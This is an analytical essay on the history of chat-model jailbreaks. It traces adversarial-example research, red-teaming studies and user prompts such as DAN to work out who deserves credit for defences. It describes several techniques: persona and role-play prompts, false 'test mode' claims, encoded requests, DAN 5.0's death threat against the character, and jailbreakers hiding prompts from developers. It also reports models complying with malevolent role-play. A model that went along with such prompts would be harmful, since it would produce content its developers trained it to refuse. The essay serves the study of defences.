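# Jailbreaks found by users and jailbreaks foreseen by research: where the defences of chat models came from

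## What a jailbreak is, and how to judge who deserves credit for a defence

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a day, users had found ways around the model's refusals, and some of their prompts soon became famous, especially the role-play prompt DAN ("Do Anything Now").

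Researchers had by then spent about nine years studying inputs that make neural networks fail, and about three years attacking language models to find their faults. Developers have since built several defences, such as training models on known attacks and running separate classifiers over inputs and outputs. Some of these defences may have come from the earlier research, but developers might have built others anyway, using only users' reports. Telling the two apart requires working out what kind of failure a jailbreak is, how closely it resembles the failures researchers already knew, and what would count as evidence that a defence drew on their work.

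### How a chat model comes to refuse

A developer trains a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer adjusts a network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast amount of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text. Much of the training text comes from the internet, and Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that the model may pick up bias and toxicity from it.

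The second stage is fine-tuning on human preferences. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the base model to imitate them. Other people then compare several of the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and uses reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3. At Anthropic, some crowdworkers picked the most helpful answer, while others tried to draw out harmful answers and ranked them. Drawing out harmful answers is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system, by hand or by machine, to find its failures before others do. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

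Fine-tuning changes what a model tends to say far more than the facts it stores. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared the internal workings of base models and their fine-tuned versions. Both stored factual knowledge in the same places, but the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal differed between them.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's habit of refusing can depend largely on how its reply begins. The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each in a base version and a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned Llama model opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but when the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal and let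 it continue, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model could already continue a refusal, since refusals occur in ordinary text, so refusal training mostly had to make it start one. The fine-tuned model's token predictions on harmful answers also differed from the base model's mainly at the beginning.

Qi and colleagues offer a reason for this. People who write sample answers do not write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. And in reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

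Both are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The general finding has held up better. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a paper on how training methods shape refusal, reviews later studies in which a small part of the network produces most of a model's safe behaviour. In one, as few as 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on that behaviour. The same review reports that models can also encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a model whose refusals have weakened under further training may still hold the information that a request is harmful.

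A developer who relies on refusal training alone therefore has a model that can do the harmful thing but usually doesn't. Why it sometimes complies is less settled. Peláez-González and colleagues take two explanations from an earlier paper, *Jailbroken*. The first is that no set of preference data can cover everything the model learned in pretraining, so refusal training misses some requests. The second is that the developer also trains the model to be helpful, and a request can be worded so that this training overrides the refusal training. Both explanations follow from the training method, which developers knew well before ChatGPT, so it would be odd if nobody had foreseen the general problem.

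### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language model security, titled a post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" because he kept seeing one term used for the other. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of those of the application's developer or user. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a statement in which Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, describes such attackers, who hide instructions in websites or emails to trick an AI agent.

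Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the user's private files to a stranger. Forwarding files is appropriate when the user asks for it, so refusal training, which works on the content of requests, gives the model little reason to decline. The problem is that this request comes from someone other than the user. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the weakness to the fact that a language model receives data and instructions through one channel. It likens this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website visitor types a database command where the program expects data. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but NIST notes that when a third party plants an injection, the user is often the victim.

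People use the terms differently. NIST, for example, has a category of "direct" prompt injection, in which the user overrides the application's own instructions. Some attacks are both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The distinction still matters for credit, because a paper that predicted injected instructions did not necessarily predict persona prompts, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other.

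### Adversarial examples, and what changes in a chat window

The research that people most often cite as the ancestor of jailbreak research concerns adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For an image classifier the definition is exact. Let x be an image, y its correct label, and f(x) the label that the classifier gives it. The attacker looks for a change d such that

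f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and e is the largest size the attacker may use. Researchers often measure size by the largest change to any single pixel value and set e at 8/255. That is about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest, a change few people would notice.

Finding d is straightforward. In training, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce its error. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the error. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking published defences, gives the standard example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but after a change that people can hardly see, it labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

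The definition depends on the limit e. Without it, the attacker could swap the cat for a dog, and the label "dog" would then be correct. Real attackers need not respect any such limit, and researchers knew that. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for security. The limit was useful because it let everyone measure defences by the same standard. Even with the limit, the problem remained unsolved. Carlini puts the total at more than nine thousand papers in ten years, with very limited progress.

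Hardly any of the formula applies to chat. An image attack succeeds only relative to a particular starting image, but a chat model should never give instructions for a bomb, for example, whatever the prompt. There is no small distance e to stay within, because it doesn't matter how far the attacker's prompt is from an innocent original, and often there is no original. The attacker may write anything, at any length, over several turns.

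There is also no y, meaning no single correct output. A picture of a cat has one correct label, but a request has countless acceptable and unacceptable answers. Carlini asks what mathematical function would equal 1 whenever a model gives bomb-making instructions and 0 otherwise, and nobody has written one down. Researchers mostly use another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues note that many such judges classify any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the reply is harmless, and that attackers can fool the judges too.

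The loss of a clear target also changes who is good at attacking. Automated search easily beat people at attacking image classifiers. But Rando and colleagues report that attacks devised by hand still outperformed automated ones at finding the worst cases in language models, partly because text comes in discrete tokens, which gradient methods handle badly, and partly because role-play and persuasion are hard to express as a quantity to maximise. An amateur with a persona prompt could therefore succeed where a laboratory's search program failed, which strengthens the users' claim to have found something new.

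Some researchers think chat models should be easier to defend than image classifiers. They argue that a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier must still tell cats from guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that a chat model can reveal the same harmful knowledge in many forms, including through answers to a series of harmless-looking questions. When asked whether text is easier to defend because it has far fewer possible inputs than images, Carlini said it might be, but he worried that its defences would be harder to check. He said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he doubted that anyone in the world could do the same for a language model.

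A defence that depends on the limit e therefore cannot carry over from images to chat unchanged. More general ideas can, such as training on attacks or testing a defence against someone who knows how it works. Borrowing a general idea is harder to prove than reusing a formula, so the tests for giving credit must be explicit.

### Priority, transmission and the counterfactual

Research has priority if it described the weakness, or the defence, before users exposed the need for it. The evidence is the dates on which papers appeared, users posted prompts and developers changed products, but the verdict also depends on how broadly the discovery is described. Rando and colleagues trace attempts to fool a classifier back to spam filters in 2004. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first showing, in 2013, that imperceptible changes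 can fool deep neural networks. A persona prompt that gets a chat model to drop its rules is much more specific than either. Research will always come first if the weakness is described as broadly as "neural networks can be fooled", and users always will if it is described narrowly enough. A fair description is specific enough that a developer could have known from it what to fix. The dates are also incomplete, since developers do not publish most of their internal testing.

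Even when it is clear who had an idea first, that may not settle who deserves credit for a defence. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out that two people could communicate in secret without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised essentially Cocks's method the following year. The engineers who built the encryption that came to protect commerce on the internet drew on the American work, not on the earlier results at GCHQ.

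Transmission was missing there, meaning use of the research by the people who built the defence. Methods, data, citations and careers can all be evidence of it, but some are stronger evidence than others. Shared data or code is hard to explain any other way. A shared method is strong evidence if it is unusual. SmoothLLM, a proposed defence, feeds a model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers. NIST describes it as motivated by randomised smoothing, an older technique for making classifiers robust. A developer reading user complaints would be unlikely to think of that, though SmoothLLM is a proposal in a paper, and its origin doesn't prove that any company uses it. An obvious method is much weaker evidence. Training a model on the prompts that beat it resembles adversarial training, in which researchers train a classifier on attacks against it so that it learns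 to resist them. But it also resembles the way any software firm fixes reported bugs, so developers could have arrived at it without the research.

Citations can overstate or understate a paper's influence. Authors write a related-work section to place their paper among others, often after the work is done, so a citation there does not show that anyone used the cited work. A company that announces a defence in a blog post may cite nobody, even if it relied heavily on earlier research. Researchers' careers can supply some of the missing evidence. Rando and Carlini both give Anthropic as their affiliation in *Position*, and Carlini was publishing attacks on image defences by 2017. A hire of this kind shows that the company had access to the knowledge, but not whether it reached the team that built the defence in time to be used.

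The counterfactual test is to ask what developers would have built from user reports alone, when, and how well it would have worked. No document can show this, so the evidence has to come from comparing developers who faced the same jailbreaks and responded differently, and from reasoning about what a user report contains. Somebody who posts a working DAN prompt gives the developer an example to train against and a reason to act quickly, but no way to measure whether the retrained model will resist the next prompt, and no warning that it probably won't.

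Hindsight distorts this test more than the other two. A defence looks obvious once it exists, which makes it easier to believe that user reports would have been enough. People can just as easily assume that a defence could only have arrived the way it did. Public-key encryption would probably have been invented soon even without Diffie and Hellman, since Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, was working independently towards the same idea. Comparisons between AI developers are also unreliable, because their staff read the same papers and move between companies, so a firm that seems to have managed without the research may have absorbed it anyway. Research can also deserve credit for a defence that would have been built eventually. If it brought a working defence forward by two years, it made a difference to everyone who used the model in those two years.

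## What researchers had published before ChatGPT's release

By November 2022 researchers had two quite different ways of making a language model fail. Some used optimisation, in which a program changed the input, measured the effect on the model and kept the changes that did the most damage. Others tried to lead a chatbot into saying something harmful, either by talking to it themselves or by having a second model do so. The optimisation work came first and had already established some facts that later proved true of jailbreaks, although the conversational work looks like the closer precedent because ChatGPT's early users typed ordinary English.

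### Inputs found by optimisation

This line of work began with the adversarial images that Szegedy and colleagues described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a follow-up that Szegedy co-wrote, summarises their findings. A standard optimisation method reliably produced such images, and the same image often fooled other networks, including those with a different design or those trained on different photographs. Because of this property, called transfer, an attacker who cannot inspect the target can prepare the attack on a substitute.

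Szegedy and colleagues also tried training a network on altered images. The network generalised better, but the method was impractical because each training step needed its own computationally heavy search. The follow-up introduced a way to generate the images with much less computation, though it noted that no network yet resisted such changes while matching the best accuracy on ordinary pictures. This method, adversarial training, was therefore published almost nine years before ChatGPT, and doubts about how well it worked followed within a year. Most later image defences also failed, and researchers are still trying to understand the problem, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

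Robin Jia and Percy Liang applied the idea to text in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They tested systems that answer questions about a paragraph by adding to each paragraph a sentence that resembled an answer to the question. Human readers mostly ignored the extra sentence, but the systems' average accuracy fell by about half. Anyone could see the added sentence, so the earlier limit on the size of a change no longer applied. Jia and Liang required only that the correct answer stay the same.

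Their sentences worked on one question at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a few words or word fragments that would push a model towards a chosen output when placed beside any text in a dataset. The search used the model's gradients, so it needed access to the weights. It averaged the effect over many texts so that success did not depend on any one of them.

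Very short sequences were enough to cause errors. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. When a model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, a single added word cut its accuracy from about 90% to under 1% on pairs where it did. One sequence led a reading-comprehension model to give the same violent answer to 72% of the questions that began with "why".

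GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, presented a new difficulty because a text generator has no single wrong label to aim for. Wallace and colleagues instead gave their search a set of sample racist statements and looked for a sequence that made similar text more probable. The search produced a nonsense string six tokens long. They put it in front of GPT-2, read 100 of the continuations, and counted 98% as offensive or about race and 63% as explicitly racist. The string contained the name of a racial group, so they also tried that word alone, and only 2% of the continuations were explicitly racist. The original string also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, where 58% of the continuations were explicitly racist.

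In 2019, Wallace and colleagues showed that a short string could steer GPT-2 towards racist text. They warned that people could share such strings, which would let anybody attack a model without access to its weights. Jailbreaks later spread by copying in much this way. But GPT-2 was a base model that nobody had trained to refuse anything, so the experiment did not show that a string could overcome a refusal. The string was also gibberish, and Wallace and colleagues left the search for grammatical ones to future work. A developer who read the paper would have learned that short, reusable attacks existed, but not that a user might get the same effect by asking the model to play a part.

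### Conversations meant to make a chatbot misbehave

Users helped prompt the research on conversational models. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after people got it to send racist and sexual messages to its more than 50,000 followers on Twitter. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with Microsoft's admission that it had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and presents its method as a way to catch such oversights before release. So the researchers who anticipated some of what ChatGPT's users did were partly responding to users of an earlier chatbot, and without any users their research might have taken a different course.

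One of the first organised attempts came from Emily Dinan and colleagues in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). They asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would pass as safe, retrained the classifier on the messages that got through, and repeated the process. The target was a classifier rather than a chatbot, but developers later applied the same cycle to jailbreaks.

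In 2021, Jing Xu, Dinan and others published Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset of about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to draw offensive replies from three chatbots. The chatbots were small even then, at 345 million to 2.7 billion parameters according to Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Xu and colleagues used the conversations to build defences, including one that detected offensive messages from the user and returned a canned response. OpenAI published its own moderation model in 2022.

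Paying people to write attacks is slow, so in February 2022 Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used a language model instead. One model wrote questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. The target was a version of DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. It had no refusal training, but a hand-written introduction before each conversation described it as respectful, polite and inclusive. Perez and colleagues trained the classifier on Xu and colleagues' data. The shared data is strong evidence that one group of researchers drew on another's work, but it does not yet link that work to a product.

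In the simplest version, the attacking model received a one-line instruction to list questions that one might ask somebody. It wrote half a million, and 18,444 of them drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues then tried to improve the attacker by showing it questions that had worked, fine-tuning it on those questions, and finally using reinforcement learning. This last method rewarded it for each offensive reply it drew and penalised it for drifting too far from ordinary text. The table compares the results with those for the questions that people had written for Xu and colleagues.

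| Who or what wrote the questions | Offensive replies | Questions offensive in themselves | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a one-line instruction | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Model shown earlier successes | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on earlier successes | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
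| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

The attacker trained with the weak penalty succeeded most often, but its questions were repetitive. 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because it had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Many of the successful questions from the simplest version similarly invited the chatbot to imagine a day without rules or an act without consequences, and the chatbot went along with the premise. These questions resemble persona prompts, which also offer the model an imaginary situation in which its rules do not apply. Perez and colleagues suggested giving the chatbot more examples of a speaker who rejects a premise or declines to answer, in effect proposing refusal training.

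Perez and colleagues also let the two models talk for up to 16 turns. When the attacking model was trying to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise over the conversation, and each offensive reply made another more likely. Some conversations began harmlessly but, after becoming offensive, stayed that way. A test that stops after one question misses this. They recommended ending an offensive conversation as early as possible.

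Perez and colleagues gave what reads as a fair forecast of outside attacks. They wrote that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to cover an enormous range of possible inputs, and that an attack on one model may transfer to another. Outsiders may also find a kind of harm that the company never thought to test for, since a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation. They also listed the company's advantages, which are that it can run more tests than outsiders, see inside the model, and fix faults before release. They proposed training the attacking model and the target together, so that each would have to improve in response to the other.

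The automated attacker found things that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases that most strongly signalled an offensive reply, 37 appeared nowhere in Xu and colleagues' data. But the attacker could find only what its classifier could detect. Most of the study concerned offensive language, with further tests for leaked training data, real people's contact details and bias against groups. The study did not test whether the chatbot would help with a crime.

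### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic ran a much larger study with human attackers. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something obnoxious, offensive or harmful. Each attempt was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end the worker rated the attack from 0 (unsuccessful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic used the workers' choices between replies to train a reward model, which the paper calls a preference model, to score replies for harmlessness.

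The workers did not know which assistant they were attacking. The assistants were of four types, each in three sizes (2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters). The plain model was a base model given one sample conversation so that it would behave like an assistant. The prompted model was given 14 sample conversations that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies each time and offered the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. The last type was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the preference model supplying the reward.

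The best-known result is that the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no such trend. This was encouraging to anyone who hoped that bigger models would be safer, but it is based on the preference model's lowest score in each conversation. The workers' own ratings of how well their attacks succeeded showed no clear trend with size for any type. RLHF had also trained these models to please the preference model, so good scores are to be expected, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Larger models may simply be better at earning them.

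Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, apparently because they tended to give evasive replies. The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because in their earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts, prompting a model with sample conversations had made it much less toxic. They suggest that a fixed list is a weaker test than a person who can try something else when the first attempt fails.

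Even the most resistant models sometimes produced harmful replies, and workers considered about 35% of all their attacks successful. But people who had read the same conversation often disagreed about whether the attack had worked. When three reviewers judged a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This disagreement made a successful attack harder to identify than an image classifier's error, which is a matter of fact.

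The attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected reflect the workers who wrote them. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the data, and some reused a template because their pay depended on how many conversations they finished. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were the most common topics. Requests for help with lying or cheating were less common but succeeded relatively often, possibly because they were subtler. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. When workers asked for instructions for a bomb or a drug, the researchers were not sure the workers knew enough to judge the answers.

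Anthropic's staff had also attacked the models informally, and in the paper's discussion of limitations they describe a "roleplay attack" that was missing from the workers' data. When they asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, it produced harmful and offensive text. In one case the character was modelled on the users of a notoriously abusive internet forum. They explained that the attack exploits the model's helpfulness, since playing a character on request is helpful. *Jailbroken* later used essentially the same conflict between helpfulness and refusal to explain why jailbreaks work.

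Ganguli and colleagues published a persona prompt in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Unlike GPT-2 or the Gopher chatbot, the RLHF model they attacked had been trained against harmful replies, so the attack counts as a jailbreak in the full sense. They gave it only a few sentences, did not report how often it worked or try to fix it, and said they would document more such failures later. They released their data so that others could study attacks and build defences, but said that it did not include the role-play attacks. A developer who trained a model on all 38,961 conversations would therefore still have had no examples of the technique that soon made DAN famous.

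Ganguli and colleagues say they were heavily inspired by earlier adversarial testing of language systems. But they set aside the large body of optimisation research that learns adversarial examples automatically, because such examples often seem "arbitrary and unintelligible to humans" and so belong to a different kind of attack. Perez and colleagues made the same distinction, and chose to generate well-formed questions because those resemble what real users might type. Ethan Perez was an author of both papers, so the agreement is not entirely independent. Still, the researchers whose work was closest to later jailbreaks saw the gibberish strings as a related but separate subject, which counts against giving the image research direct credit for everything that followed.

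### Redwood's story writer and ChatGPT

In 2022 Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, tried to make a story-writing model that would never describe violence, however strongly the prompt invited it. The researchers used violent fiction as a test case because they wanted to know whether training could make a model avoid one kind of behaviour almost without exception. This mattered to them because a more powerful system might do serious damage with a single failure.

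The writer Scott Alexander had covered Redwood's project on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in November 2022, and he saw ChatGPT's release as the same experiment in public. He wrote that December that Redwood had needed about 6,000 examples of failures to halve the rate at which new ones turned up, and that clever prompts still got through at the end. He expected OpenAI to collect far more examples, because its users were finding them for free. He guessed that each further 6,000 might halve the rate again, without it ever reaching zero. On that guess, 60,000 examples would reduce the rate about a thousandfold, which could still leave many failures in a product with millions of users.

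Alexander describes Redwood's method as the same RLHF that OpenAI used, but Redwood's paper, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), describes a separate classifier that screened the story model's continuations. Contractors looked for violent passages that the classifier wrongly let through, and Redwood added these to the classifier's training data. The project is still comparable to ChatGPT, since both teams trained on failures that people had found and both discovered that people could find more. But it should be credited as a forerunner of safety classifiers at least as much as of refusal training.

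Redwood also found that after several rounds of repair, the next fault was about twice as hard to find, a measurement that user reports could not provide. A company that knew this before launch had reason to expect fixing individual prompts to be slow.

### What was on record by November 2022

Published research had shown that many kinds of neural networks fail on inputs that attackers choose, that attacks can transfer between models, and that one short string can work on many inputs. It had also shown that a chatbot can become more offensive over several turns, and that a program can search for attacks by following gradients or by using another language model. These findings were specific enough for a developer to see that testing a chatbot should involve people who adapt their attacks, long conversations, and automation where possible.

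Researchers had also described role-play before ChatGPT's release, which weakens the popular idea that users discovered it afterwards. Ganguli and colleagues gave it only a few sentences, but a developer could have learned from them what to try and why it worked. Users still added a great deal by showing that the method worked on a product anyone could open and by producing the many variants a developer would need for training.

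Other jailbreaks have no clear precedent in these papers. Alexander reports that within days of the release, ChatGPT answered requests it would normally refuse if the user wrote them in an encoding used for computer data or in the baby talk of an internet subculture. Earlier researchers had fooled toxicity filters with misspellings, which worked because the filters could not recognise the words. ChatGPT, by contrast, understood the requests, but its refusal training did not carry over to their unusual form. None of the conversational studies reports trying this. Their attackers wrote ordinary English, and the smaller models of 2019 to 2021 might not have understood anything else.

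None of these papers had used optimisation to find a string that overcame refusal training. Wallace and colleagues searched for strings this way, but their model had no refusal training. Ganguli and colleagues tested a model that did, using human attackers instead of optimisation. Prompt injection had a separate history, with public reports beginning in the autumn of 2022.

Companies may have known more than they published. Ganguli and colleagues note that most organisations that attack their own systems have strong reasons to keep the results private, since these can be embarrassing and the data is offensive. The role-play finding came from informal testing inside Anthropic, and outsiders know of it only because the researchers chose to mention it. OpenAI's staff could have made the same discovery before the launch without any public record of it, so publication dates can show that researchers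 anticipated what users later did, but not that OpenAI was unprepared for it.

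## The jailbreaks users found in ChatGPT's first year

On ChatGPT's release day, 30 November 2022, users posted several ways around its refusals. When asked directly how to hotwire a car, ChatGPT normally replied that this was illegal and could be dangerous. It often complied when users asked for the same information in another form, such as a scene in a story, lines for an actor or a poem. Other users told the model that it had entered a test mode in which its usual rules did not apply. These methods took only ordinary English and some patience, and users shared screenshots of the results on Twitter and Reddit.

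### The first week

On 4 and 5 December one blogger tested methods that others had posted, mostly using the hotwiring question so that the results could be compared. Simply telling ChatGPT that it was in a different mode worked on 4 December. By the next day it replied that it could not enter any mode but its default one, though a longer version of the same claim still worked. Requests for a rap, a poem, code or a dialogue sometimes worked. Ordering the model to ignore the content filter worked only after repeated reminders. Stating something false so that the model would correct it seemed to add nothing, because a direct question drew at least as much detail.

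These tests were informal. ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt can fail once and work the next time, and one user found that pressing the button for a second answer was often enough. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had changed anything. But another user reported that prompts copied word for word had stopped working within days, and the new reply about modes looks like a deliberate repair. If so, OpenAI had blocked one wording of the claim without fixing the underlying weakness.

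A jailbreak could also succeed without producing a very useful answer. One reader thought ChatGPT's hotwiring instructions seemed to be written by somebody who had only seen it done in films.

### DAN and its successors

The first DAN prompt appeared on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, in mid-December. Getahun (2023) interviewed its author for *Breaking ChatGPT*. He is a college student studying electrical engineering who posts as walkerspider. He got the idea while scrolling through the forum, where other users were making "evil" versions of ChatGPT. He wanted a neutral character that would ignore the preset restrictions, partly because he thought they were also blocking material that should have been allowed. The prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing.

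DAN therefore drew directly on other users' posts. Its author mentioned no research in his account, and although Anthropic had described a role-play attack that August, the description took up only a few sentences of a long paper. He may have read something relevant that didn't come up in a short press interview. But he had plenty of users' examples to work from, and those and an afternoon of trial and error are enough to explain how he arrived at DAN.

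Others soon took up the idea. David Blunk, who made DAN 3.0, told Getahun that there was a "fun side" to getting ChatGPT to break its rules. In February 2023 a user called SessionGloomy made a version known as DAN 5.0, which gave the character a supply of tokens and threatened it with death if it went back to refusing. The threat exploited the model's tendency to keep a story consistent. SessionGloomy wanted to see whether the prompt could get past the filters and how popular the post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. The makers who spoke to Getahun generally accepted that ChatGPT should have some filters, but all of them had complaints about its existing ones. A developer who read the forum could thus learn which harmful requests the model granted and which harmless ones it refused.

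Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could add jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. He told Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, that a successful prompt felt like unlocking the next level. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society placed people like him in a tradition of hobbyists who began manipulating the telephone system in the 1950s. The word "jailbreak" comes from the same culture, since iPhone owners had used it for removing Apple's restrictions. Jailbreaks may therefore come from this hobbyist tradition as well as from research on adversarial examples, and the people who explained themselves to reporters fit the hobbyist tradition better.

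### What the early jailbreakers knew of the research

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers started with the most active participants in the public discussion and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, research scientists, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems), an artist, a game designer and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and some worked for Microsoft or Google.

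Some of these people had written some of the research themselves, so the popular picture of jailbreakers as amateurs is only partly right. The participants thanked in the acknowledgements include Ian Ribeiro, co-author of a November 2022 paper on prompt injection, and Hyrum Anderson, co-author of a book on attacks against machine learning.

The research was not always much help to people who knew it. One professional red-teamer told Inie and colleagues that their own team had started with an algorithmic framework from the academic literature. For the next systems they attacked, they "went back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for six months. They had to work out which tools to use when a model's output is text rather than a number, a difficulty that image classifiers do not pose.

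Research on adversarial examples did give another participant a way to test prompts, though the prompts themselves had to come from elsewhere. That research distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see inside the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only its outputs. The participant compared knowing an application's hidden instructions to knowing a model's weights. By writing the hidden instructions himself, he could check whether an attack had really made the model disobey them.

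Inie and colleagues sort the methods in their study into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Many are familiar ways of influencing people, such as claiming authority or starting with a small request and gradually asking for more. Others come from fiction and games, and a few from programming. Some participants called the activity alchemy or spellcasting because they could not say why one prompt worked and another did not. Most participants attacked models mainly out of curiosity or for fun, in their own time, and an attempt usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

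Users also learned from one another. One participant thought the whole scene was perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who picked up each other's ideas like performers in improvised theatre. A few people gathered the scattered examples into collections, which model developers also consulted. But most participants kept no systematic record of their prompts or the model's answers, so a developer relying on their examples would have seen many successes and had little idea how often each prompt failed.

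The study was not designed to measure how much research jailbreakers had read. Its participants were unusually prominent, and probably knew more of the research than the average person who pasted DAN into ChatGPT. Even so, the study reports no participant saying that a paper on adversarial examples had given them the idea for a jailbreak.

### How 1,405 jailbreaks spread and how well they worked

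*Do Anything Now* (2023), by Shen, Chen and colleagues, is the largest study of users' prompts from this period. They collected 15,140 prompts, dated December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets, and classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

They relied mainly on users to identify the jailbreaks. They counted a prompt as a jailbreak if it had a tag such as "jailbreak" or "bypass", or if it came from a forum or website devoted to jailbreaking. As a check, three people independently labelled a sample of 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. Their agreement was 0.925 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This shows that people can recognise a jailbreak, but it does not directly measure how often the users' tags were correct. A tag also records what the poster intended, whether or not the prompt worked.

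Shen and colleagues report 131 jailbreak "communities", which are groups of similar texts rather than people. They measured how many single-character edits it would take to turn each prompt into every other prompt, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters among the links. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days, while the larger ones came from 24 accounts and circulated for 208 days.

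In the study's data, the cluster containing DAN and its close variants ran from 8 January to 11 October 2023, but the first DAN prompt dates from December 2022. The earlier start is missing because the study's prompts from r/ChatGPT begin only in February 2023, and its whole dataset has fewer than ten jailbreaks from December 2022. The data are a good guide to how jailbreaks spread during 2023, but they can't show who thought of a method first.

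Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 continued for more than 100 days. The most prolific user posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and soon adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Some users also hid their jailbreaks from developers. One cluster of prompts began on Discord, where outsiders need an invitation, and took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found posters asking others not to share these prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A company that relied on public posts would have learned of the prompts more than three months after they appeared on Discord.

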